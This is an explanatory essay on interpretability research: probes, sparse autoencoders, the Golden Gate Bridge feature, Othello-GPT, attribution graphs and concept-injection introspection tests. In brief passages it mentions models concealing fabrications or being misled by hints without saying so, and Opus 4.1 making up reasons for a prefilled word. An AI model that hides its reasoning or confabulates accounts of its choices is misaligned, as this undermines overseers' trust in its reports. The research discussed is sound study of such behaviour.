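Testing a probe on new cities doesn't remove every risk, because a probe is itself a trained classifier and may learn the property instead of finding it in the model. Suppose a model has one number that is 1 when the text is about a bridge and 0 otherwise, another that does the same for San Francisco, and nothing for the Golden Gate Bridge. A linear probe could add the two numbers and classify a text as being about the Golden Gate Bridge whenever the total is above 1.5. It would do very well on new texts, except those about the Bay Bridge, even though only the probe, and not the model, combined the two numbers.

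Researchers reduce this risk by keeping probes simple, since a more powerful probe can compute more on its own. They can also train the same probe on the activations of an untrained network. If the probe does equally well there, its success is no evidence that the model learned anything. Even with these checks, a probe can find only what researchers thought to look for.

### Features as directions

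An activation with 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe measures how far that point lies in one direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent each feature as a direction in this space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever the text involves, each multiplied by a strength. An activation from a sentence about the tall, pyramid-shaped peak of the Matterhorn would have large components in the directions for tallness, pyramids, peaks and perhaps the Matterhorn.

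For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, a representation's strength may correspond to how loud the thing is. Being the Matterhorn is not a matter of degree, so Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the strength in such cases measures how relevant the text makes the thing to predicting the next token.

A model can represent many more features than it has dimensions if their directions can be slightly off a right angle to each other. Researchers call this superposition. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at exact right angles, and there are far more things than that to write about. But two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, which puts them about one degree off a right angle.

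Superposition causes interference, because every active feature slightly affects the reading for every other one. If k features are active with a strength of 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the false reading for an inactive feature is typically around √(k/4096). With 100 active features that is about 0.16, which is easy to tell from a real 1. With 10,000 it is about 1.6, which makes the readings useless. Superposition therefore works only because any given passage involves a small fraction of the things a model can represent.

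Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that superposition may turn out to be wrong. They compare it to the caloric theory of heat, which was false but a useful working hypothesis in its time. If superposition is right, it explains why looking at individual neurons, the units that compute the numbers in an activation, reveals so little, since one neuron can contribute to hundreds of features.

### Sparse autoencoders

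A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features without anyone deciding in advance what they are. In 2023 researchers at Anthropic used one to extract interpretable features from a tiny model with a single layer, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the activation x at one layer for every token.
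2. Have an encoder compute a strength for each of a large number of candidate features, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Any feature that would come out negative is switched off.
3. Have a decoder rebuild the activation from those strengths, x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant.
4. Adjust the weights, directions and constants by gradient descent to reduce the average loss.
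5. For each feature, collect the texts where it is strongest and work out what they have in common.

The loss for one activation is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part is a penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by λ. Without the penalty the method would be useless, because there are more features than dimensions and therefore countless ways to rebuild any activation perfectly. The penalty favors solutions that use only a few features.

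Here is a small example with two dimensions and three features, each with a direction of length 1. The direction is (1, 0) for bridges, (0, 1) for San Francisco, and (0.6, 0.8) for the Golden Gate Bridge. The constant is zero, λ is 0.1, and the activation is (3, 4).

| Active features | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Bridge at 3, San Francisco at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
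| Golden Gate Bridge at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Golden Gate Bridge at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The loss is lowest when only the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, at slightly less than full strength. This shrinkage is a known side effect of the penalty.

The example also shows that the autoencoder can learn a unit that the model doesn't have, much as the probe did. A model that had only a bridge direction and a San Francisco direction would produce exactly the same activation, (3, 4), and the autoencoder would still learn a single feature for the combination if it came up often enough. One way to check is to use a text about the Bay Bridge, which would activate the supposed Golden Gate Bridge feature just as strongly if the model had only those two directions.

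### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized chat model at the time. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the network, where they expected to find the most abstract features. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million that did.

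One of the live features was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the passages that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clear match. The strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge. At weaker levels, the feature also responded to similar bridges, other San Francisco landmarks and tourist attractions. This counts against the idea that the feature was only a sum of "bridge" and "San Francisco", though it might still be a more elaborate sum.

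The weak activations bothered some readers. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that most of the time the feature is active, the input has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues answer that the strongest activations have the most effect on what the model does. People's concepts have blurry edges too, and a suspension bridge in Lisbon may well remind somebody of San Francisco. But the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" fits only the feature's strongest activations.

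To test the Golden Gate Bridge feature in other languages, the researchers took the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and deleted any English in brackets. In every case, the feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The bridge's names in these languages share hardly any tokens, and some are written in different scripts, so the feature can't have been responding to a particular string of characters.

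Each of those sentences contained the bridge's name, however. Pictures of the bridge are a better test because they don't name it, and the feature responded to them too. Sonnet could process images, but the autoencoder had trained only on activations from text, so the feature's connection to pictures must have come from Sonnet.

The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Sonnet now answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, instead of its usual answer that it was an AI and had no physical form. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version with the feature turned up, called Golden Gate Claude. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison describes asking it to name a pet pelican. It suggested "Golden Gate", citing the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

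The researchers had named the feature by looking at what activated it. When they turned it up, the model wrote about what the name described, even in conversations where the feature would normally have been inactive.

Some less famous features are better evidence of abstraction. One responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages (Python, C and Scheme) but ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to adding a number to a piece of text. All of these mistakes stop code from working, though they have no word in common.

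Another feature responded to the names of functions that add numbers. When a function named "bar" did its adding only by calling a second function, the feature still responded to "bar". When the second function multiplied instead, the feature did not respond. The name "bar" was the same in both cases, so Sonnet had to distinguish them by what the code did.

### States shared across languages

"Golden Gate Bridge" is a proper name, and a model might learn translations of famous names as a special case. If a model shares states across languages more generally, it would do so for ordinary words too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this and introduces a technique called the Jacobian lens.

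The lens measures what an activation disposes a model to write. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how much a small change in the activation there would change the activation at the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ gives something like a final activation, which the model's last step converts into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are a rough list of what the model is disposed to mention, whether or not it ever does.

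When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", it gave the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" along with the Chinese answer. The researchers then replaced the directions for those English words with the directions for "long" and "longer", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Sonnet answered with the Chinese word for "long".

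A state that the lens labels with an English word helped produce a Chinese answer. The word "Chinese" also appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model kept the meaning and the language of the reply partly separate. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model in some sense "thinks in English", and note that earlier work also found multilingual models using a shared representation close to English. But the lens can only label a state with tokens, so a language-neutral state would look the same if training on mostly English text had placed it closer to English words than to Chinese ones. The difference hardly matters to the question of concepts, because in both cases one state serves two languages.

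Search systems often turn each document into a list of numbers and look for documents with similar lists. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find and remove the part of the list that depends on the language. This improves searches across languages, which also suggests that the numbers for a document's meaning are similar in different languages, because removing the language would otherwise have helped little.

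This sharing is only partial. The survey also covers work on representations that depend on a text's script, so a fair test should compare the same content in different scripts. Even in Sonnet, features for Python's basic syntax carried over to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a very different one.

### Whether such features amount to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features of this kind give a model conceptual understanding. They take understanding something to mean grasping how things are connected. The most basic case is recognising that different descriptions or images are about the same thing. For example, "San Francisco's most famous landmark", "the orange bridge over the strait" and a photograph of the bridge at sunset all refer to the Golden Gate Bridge. They hold, as Millikan does, that recognising this sameness is a central function of concepts.

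A network that only predicts tokens would learn representations that stand for things because they improve its predictions. A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge will probably continue differently from one about the Brooklyn Bridge, so a model that can tell them apart predicts better. The model will not learn a distinction that never improves a prediction. Since the same thing can be described in many ways, it helps to connect all the descriptions to one internal state instead of learning separately how to continue after each.

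They then raise an objection to their own argument. Any system that compresses text well will have states that correlate with things in the world, simply because those things influence what people write. A state can correlate with the bridge without being about it. So they add two requirements from other philosophers.

One requirement is that the state must help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains its success. They think the experiment with the amplified feature meets this requirement. The experiment shows that the state can drive what Sonnet writes, but the feature was set to ten times its normal maximum, far outside ordinary use.

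The other requirement is that the model can apply the concept wrongly, as Golden Gate Claude did when it described itself as a bridge. Beckmann and Queloz, like Goldstein and Levinstein, count training as the kind of selection that makes such a use a mistake.

They conclude only that the model has a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding, which they place on the lowest of three tiers. On the second tier, a model connects its features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. On the third, it finds a principle that covers many facts, as the small network did when it stopped memorising sums and began to use trigonometry. They also think these mechanisms exist alongside memorised text and crude rules of thumb.

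In this division, the fact that bridges stay where they are belongs on the second tier, with other facts about bridges. Oddly, a model could therefore understand the concept of a bridge, in Beckmann and Queloz's sense, and still fail Hofstadter's test by accepting that a bridge was moved across Egypt. A supporter of the theory theory would reject this, since on that account having the concept includes knowing some of what bridges do. Beckmann and Queloz have probably described something necessary for having a concept of a bridge, but many philosophers would not consider it sufficient.

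### Do the features belong to the model?

The argument also assumes that the autoencoder finds features already in the model, but there are several reasons to doubt this.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, erasing what the models had learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of these random networks, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had another language model write an explanation of each feature. That model then used its explanation to judge which highlighted words had actually activated the feature. In many settings, the features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones.

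This result is less damaging than it sounds, because a feature can be easy to explain without being abstract. Even a random network gives the same word a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to the word "serendipitous". That description explains the feature very well. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, the features covered more tokens in the later layers, as one would expect if they were becoming more abstract, whereas in random networks they mostly stayed tied to one token or a few.

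So a high average score doesn't show that a model has learned concepts. But the results from random networks are no reason to doubt the Golden Gate Bridge feature in particular, because nothing in a random network would make it respond alike to the bridge's Greek name, its Korean name and a photograph of it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) is harder to answer. The researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and tested whether four types of autoencoder could find those features. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a decent result. But three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of features to be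 active at once, found 43%.

They also tested deliberately restricted autoencoders on real models. Some had feature directions fixed at random. In others, what activated each feature was largely random, or the directions could move only a limited distance from a random start. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their features could be explained, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of editing particular facts, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

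The limit on movement is looser than it sounds. A direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In the smaller of the two models, a random direction would typically reach only about 0.02. These autoencoders therefore had considerable room to learn real features. The ones with completely fixed parts had less room, but they also remained competitive. Korznikov and colleagues seem right to conclude that the usual scores can't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

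### Features that split or go missing

Autoencoders of different sizes also find different features in the same model. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature with the smallest autoencoder, two with the middle one and eleven with the largest. If each feature were a concept, it would be hard to say how many concepts of San Francisco the model had. Perhaps this is less of a problem than it seems, because a person's concept of San Francisco can also be divided into parts, such as the city's food, hills and rents, and nobody thinks there is a right number of parts.

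A worse problem is absorption, in which a specialised feature activates in place of a broader one. In the example with the activation (3, 4), the reconstruction with the lowest penalty used only the Golden Gate Bridge feature and left the bridge feature off. A researcher who relied on the bridge feature would conclude that a text about the Golden Gate Bridge wasn't about a bridge. Anyone with the concept of a bridge would know that it was. But the activation still has a 3 in the bridge direction, so the information is in the model and is missing only from the autoencoder's description.

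Failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with their largest autoencoder. The rarer something was in the training text, the larger the autoencoder had to be to have a feature for it. They estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion live features to have one for something that appears once in a billion tokens. A model may also represent a rare thing by combining features. They suggest that features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together be enough to represent New York City.

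### Weak results in practice

Autoencoders are often not the best tool for controlling a model, which may be a reason to doubt that they find the concepts it uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of making Llama 3.1 8B reply in a chosen language. The simple method averages the model's activations for texts in that language, subtracts the average for texts in other languages, and adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. This scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the same procedure using autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions worked on different layers, which may explain part of the gap. Autoencoders also lost much of their apparent advantage at classifying text when researchers compared them with better simple methods.

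These results are bad news for autoencoders, but they don't count against the idea that models have features. The simple method also works by adding a single direction to the activations, so its success is evidence that the model represents the language of a reply as a direction. One reply on behalf of autoencoders is that they are for discovery. Averaging requires somebody to know what they want to find, and nobody would have thought of looking for a feature that responds to trains, ferries and wormholes. (Claude 3 Sonnet had one, for transport infrastructure.)

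### "Far short of human concepts"

The position paper *From Found to Designed* (Shani, July 2026) raises a more general objection. Shani accepts that LLMs have rich "concept-like" structure but says the features researchers recover "fall far short of human concepts". Human concepts are stable across encounters and people, and they combine systematically. The design of an LLM doesn't guarantee these properties, so Shani wants developers to build concepts into models as explicit parts. For instance, training could reward a model for predicting a meaning that several wordings share, rather than an exact token.

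Shani's main evidence of instability is that only a fraction of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from different random weights. The language model stays the same across those runs, so the result is a good reason to distrust any single list of features, but it can't show that the model's own representations are unstable. The features that do reappear also tend to be the ones that matter most to how the model works.

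The point about combination is stronger, since a list of features doesn't show that the model can combine them in new ways. But the lack of a guarantee that a model will do this isn't evidence that it doesn't. Nothing guaranteed that the small network would learn trigonometry either, but it did. And if concepts had to be stable across individuals, the vet and the toddler again wouldn't count as sharing one.

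### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 try to avoid the weaknesses of autoencoders. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a theory of what the activations should contain. It assumes that text comes from hidden variables that people would recognise as concepts, such as tense, topic or sentiment, and that a passage nearly settles the value of each one. Given some further conditions, the activations x of a model that predicts tokens as well as possible are then approximately

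x ≈ A · (log-probability of each value of each concept, given the text) + b,

where A is a fixed table of weights. A feature then has a definite meaning, namely how probable the text makes it that a certain concept applies. The researchers report that a method based on this does better than sparse autoencoders across models from three families. The theorem would be a striking answer to Hofstadter if it had no assumptions, since it says that good prediction leads to representing concepts. But it assumes from the start that concepts generate text, and no real model predicts perfectly.

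The Jacobian lens doesn't need a trained autoencoder, so it avoids the problems of splitting and random starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one of its directions stands for a thing across different questions. They swapped the France direction with the China direction while the model was completing sentences about France's capital, main language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China each time. In 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, the right new answer ranked first 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words.

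That record is mixed, and the lens is also limited in what it can detect. In its basic form it has directions only for single tokens, so it has one for "France" but none for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose name takes several. It can also describe only a small part of an activation, never more than 10% of the variation. The researchers argue that this part matters most when the model reports on something or reasons about it, but it does not include everything the model represents.

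Another of these methods describes an activation in ordinary English instead of in terms of directions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in May as the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. One reads an activation and writes a description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together and scores them on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. The description replaces the short list of active features, so researchers don't have to guess what each feature represents.

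But the describer is also a language model trained on a lot of text, so a fluent description of a concept may come partly from the describer. Probes have a similar problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions make false claims about the model's input text, and that the rate doesn't fall with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, September 2026) reports that as training goes on, the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also include more unsupported details.

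Chen's fix is to learn the whole range of activations that a description could fit, rather than a single one, since a description like "something about a bridge in California" fits many. This kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth of invented details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims through other changes to the method. They also let the describer use activations from several layers and tokens at once. They tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a hint had misled a model, or that the model had made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but on some tests it got worse again when training continued too long.

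## Whether models use these representations to produce answers

A model can hold information and never use it. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are two of the numbers in an activation, and h₂ is 1 whenever the text is about a bridge. The model answers "yes" when 2h₁ + 0h₂ is above some threshold. A probe could use h₂ to detect every text about a bridge, but the model multiplies h₂ by zero, so h₂ doesn't affect its answer.

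David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Northeastern University, discusses a more realistic case in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. Researchers trained probes that read a user's age, gender, education and income from a chatbot's activations fairly accurately. Suppose the chatbot turns down a woman's loan application. The probe can't show whether her gender affected the decision, since the information may be "just hanging around". Asking the model doesn't settle the question either, because developers train models not to show bias in what they write. But researchers can find the direction that separates male from female users, flip it, and see whether the decision changes.

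Researchers call this an intervention. A good one has four steps:

1. Choose a state that seems to stand for something, such as Texas.
2. Predict what the model will write if the state stands for something else instead.
3. Change that state and leave everything else alone.
4. Make an equally large change that shouldn't have this effect, such as one in a random direction, and compare.

The comparison matters because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output somehow. The evidence that the model uses the state is the difference

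P(predicted answer | intended change) − P(predicted answer | control change).

A precise prediction makes the test much harder to pass by luck. If damaging a model's representation of Texas makes the model write nonsense, that shows very little, but if replacing it with the representation of California makes the model write "Sacramento", damage is an unlikely explanation.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

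*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. The training data consisted of lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C4, and did not include sentences, the rules or the board.

In Othello, a player puts down a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and which moves are legal depends on the current colours, which the list of moves never mentions. Even so, only 0.01% of the trained network's predictions were illegal, compared with 93.29% before training, according to The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*

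Probes could recover the whole board from Othello-GPT's activations. But these probes were small neural networks themselves, so perhaps they worked out the board from a record of the moves in the activations, and Othello-GPT never did.

The researchers therefore edited the board, using a procedure described in *Large language models learn to represent the world*, a forum comment on the study. Starting from a position, they used gradient descent to change the network's activations until the probes showed a slightly different position, then let the network continue. It now predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, although the list of moves in its input had not changed. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of reading notes, reports an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, judged against the edited board. If the board had existed only in the probe, there would be no reason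 for the network's moves to follow it.

The researchers made the edit at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also worked, though less well. It compares the activations to scratch paper on which successive layers fill in the board and read from it at the same time. After an edit to only one layer, later layers can write some of the old position back in.

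*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and Lee, 2023) removed most of the worry about the probes. Simple linear probes had failed to find the board when researchers labelled discs as black or white, but they succeeded when the labels were "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

Simple arithmetic explains the failure. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1. A linear probe that used only m and t would need numbers a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases for black give a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which together require c to be positive. The two cases for white require c to be negative, so no such probe exists.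 The network did represent the board in a simple form, but it encoded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, while the researchers had probed for the disc's colour.

With linear probes, the edit is also simpler. For each disc, researchers add the direction w for the state they want to the activation:

h → h + γw,

where γ sets the size of the change. This steers the network's moves in the same way. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edit on networks that had learned more than one version of Othello, and found that the direction for a disc in one version also worked for editing boards in another, even when the two versions' directions were only moderately similar. So comparing directions can understate what a network shares between two games, much as a probe can overstate what it uses.

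Othello-GPT also contains information that it does not always use. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* found representations of the board in networks of several sizes, but the networks used them only in certain layers and at certain points in the game.

This result clearly shows that learning to predict sequences can produce an internal model of the situation behind them. Bender, Gebru and colleagues had denied that language models have such a model. But Othello-GPT is small, with only 25 million weights according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), and a list of Othello moves completely determines the board, which in turn determines the legal next moves. Ordinary prose determines far less about the world it describes, and a model can often predict the next word of a sentence about bridges without keeping track of any bridge. Othello-GPT also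 uses its representation of the board for only one task, so it can't show the flexible use that most theories of concepts require.

### The step from Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have absorbed enough sentences containing both "Dallas" and "Austin" to go straight from one to the other. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to find out which it does.

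An attribution graph is a diagram of which features affected which others while a model processed one text. To draw one, the researchers first trained a stand-in for part of Haiku. Its 30 million features, spread across all the layers, replace the neurons that process each token separately. The attention steps keep the pattern they had in Haiku. Whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce goes into the graph as an error term that nobody can interpret.

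With the attention pattern held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of earlier features' strengths, each multiplied by the weight of its connection. The researchers can therefore trace the answer backwards to see what made it more or less likely. They delete the weak links and manually group features with related meanings.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that push the model to name a capital, and these and the Texas features together led to "Austin". The graph also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku used both a two-step route and a direct route at the same time.

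This graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues fixed the features' labels and groups, then changed the features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the ones for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Each change disrupted only the expected part of the answer, so each served as a control for the other.

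They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", though the text still said Dallas. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes they had to activate the new features more strongly.

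A store of sentences linking Dallas with Austin can't explain this, because no such sentence leads to Sacramento. Other parts of the model must be able to use the middle step to look up a capital, whichever state it stands for. This is a modest version of the combining that Evans asked for, with "the capital of" as one part and the state as the other. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar steps in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the two-step route isn't limited to one company's model.

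*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also traces how Haiku chooses what to ask next about a patient who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain under her ribs, a mild headache and nausea. These symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and Haiku activated features for it although no one had named it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) recounts that when the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku's leading suggestion changed to asking about loss of appetite. That would be a sensible question for a doctor who suspected a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, which was Haiku's second diagnosis.

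In one of the paper's experiments, Haiku completed a poem whose first line ended in "grab it" with a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and activated one for "green", "green" became a likely last word. As a control, they made the same change at each of the other tokens, and it had no effect. If the change had simply pushed Haiku to say "green", it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

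### Asking a model whether it notices a change

In these experiments, researchers change a state inside a model and observe what the model writes about something else. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, the Anthropic researcher who led the Haiku study, tried asking the model about the change itself. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes this technique as "targeted digital neurosurgery".

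To get a pattern for the concept of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The model then read that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and that it should say whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials Lindsey added the bread pattern v at one layer,

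h → h + αv,

and on others did nothing.

Naming an injected concept doesn't by itself show that the model noticed the injection, because injecting "bread" strongly enough makes a model talk about bread, much as amplifying the bridge feature made Claude talk about the bridge. Noticing the injection is harder, because the model has to say "yes" when a concept has been injected and "no" when none has. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore counts a success only when the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the concept correctly.

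With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Neither it nor any of the other released Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. (A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still raise none in 100 trials about 5% of the time.) Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and this did not make the model say "yes" more often. Random patterns were much less effective than concepts. Even at the equivalent of four times the usual strength, they led Opus 4.1 to report something on only 9 of 100 trials.

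The follow-up studies complicated this. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the best layer, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, though this was tested in only 30 trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. But neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong answers about the concept were "apple".

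The models' wrong answers were common, concrete, pleasant things. If the models had detected the content of the injected pattern, their mistakes should have resembled it, such as "toast" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald also found that stopping the injection before the model began its answer made it far less likely to name the concept. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then either guess or are pushed into the right answer by the injection.

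Even the evidence that Qwen notices injected thoughts is weaker than the false-alarm rate suggests. At one setting where Qwen did well, it also said 29% of the time that it could feel it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16% of its coherent answers. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

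*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 study by Anthropic researchers and others, looked for the rest of the explanation inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. It found features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Before chat training, the model claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the trained model, removing the tendency to refuse raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

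Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a change to the text they were reading, which suggests that they react to anything unusual in either. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) ran the injection experiment on models that process images and found a similar gap between detecting a concept and naming it. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts and only 9% of random patterns, but it named the concept in 3.3% of trials, less often than when the researchers injected the concept without asking about thoughts.

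Other attempts have failed altogether. A LessWrong post, *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b*, found no case that met Lindsey's strict standard in one of the models Lederman and Mahowald used. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of these experiments, reran many of them on a wide range of models, and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller thinks other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models, and that researchers with access to the leading companies' models now need to show that those models are different.

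Much of this argument is irrelevant to whether models have concepts, though, because having a concept of bread doesn't require noticing when it becomes active. People use thousands of concepts a day without noticing, and they are often wrong about what influenced them. A model that outputs "apple" when researchers inject its bread pattern has poor self-knowledge, but it may still use that pattern well to answer questions about baking. And a 20% success rate at detecting patterns wouldn't show that the model uses them for anything else.

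In another experiment, Lindsey gave Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. But if Lindsey first added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own choice and made up a reason for it.

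Injecting a different concept worked less well, as did adding the right pattern only after the word had appeared, so both the pattern's content and its position in the conversation mattered. Opus 4.1 seems to have compared the word with what it had been about to say, and "bread" matched only if the earlier state was about bread. The model used that state without being asked to, and guessing "apple" can't explain this.

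### States a model never reaches by itself

Each of these experiments forces a model into a state that it did not produce for that text. Lindsey acknowledges that models never encounter an injected concept in training. To suppress a feature in Haiku, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its usual value rather than to zero. Such experiments show that a representation can affect a model's answer, but perhaps not what it does when the model processes text without interference.

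This objection is stronger against the experiment with the amplified Golden Gate Bridge feature than against the Texas swap. The California features came from Haiku's own processing of the Oakland sentence, so Haiku does reach that state by itself, though not after reading "Dallas". The swap also produced a specific answer, the capital of California. An activation far outside the normal range would usually produce garbled text, as Lindsey and others saw when they injected concepts too strongly, and would be unlikely to produce that answer by chance.

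According to the same reading notes, editing also worked in a harder test of Othello-GPT, which used boards unlike any in the training data. The network still predicted legal moves on these boards, as one would expect if it applied the rules to whatever board it had rather than recalling which moves go with familiar positions.

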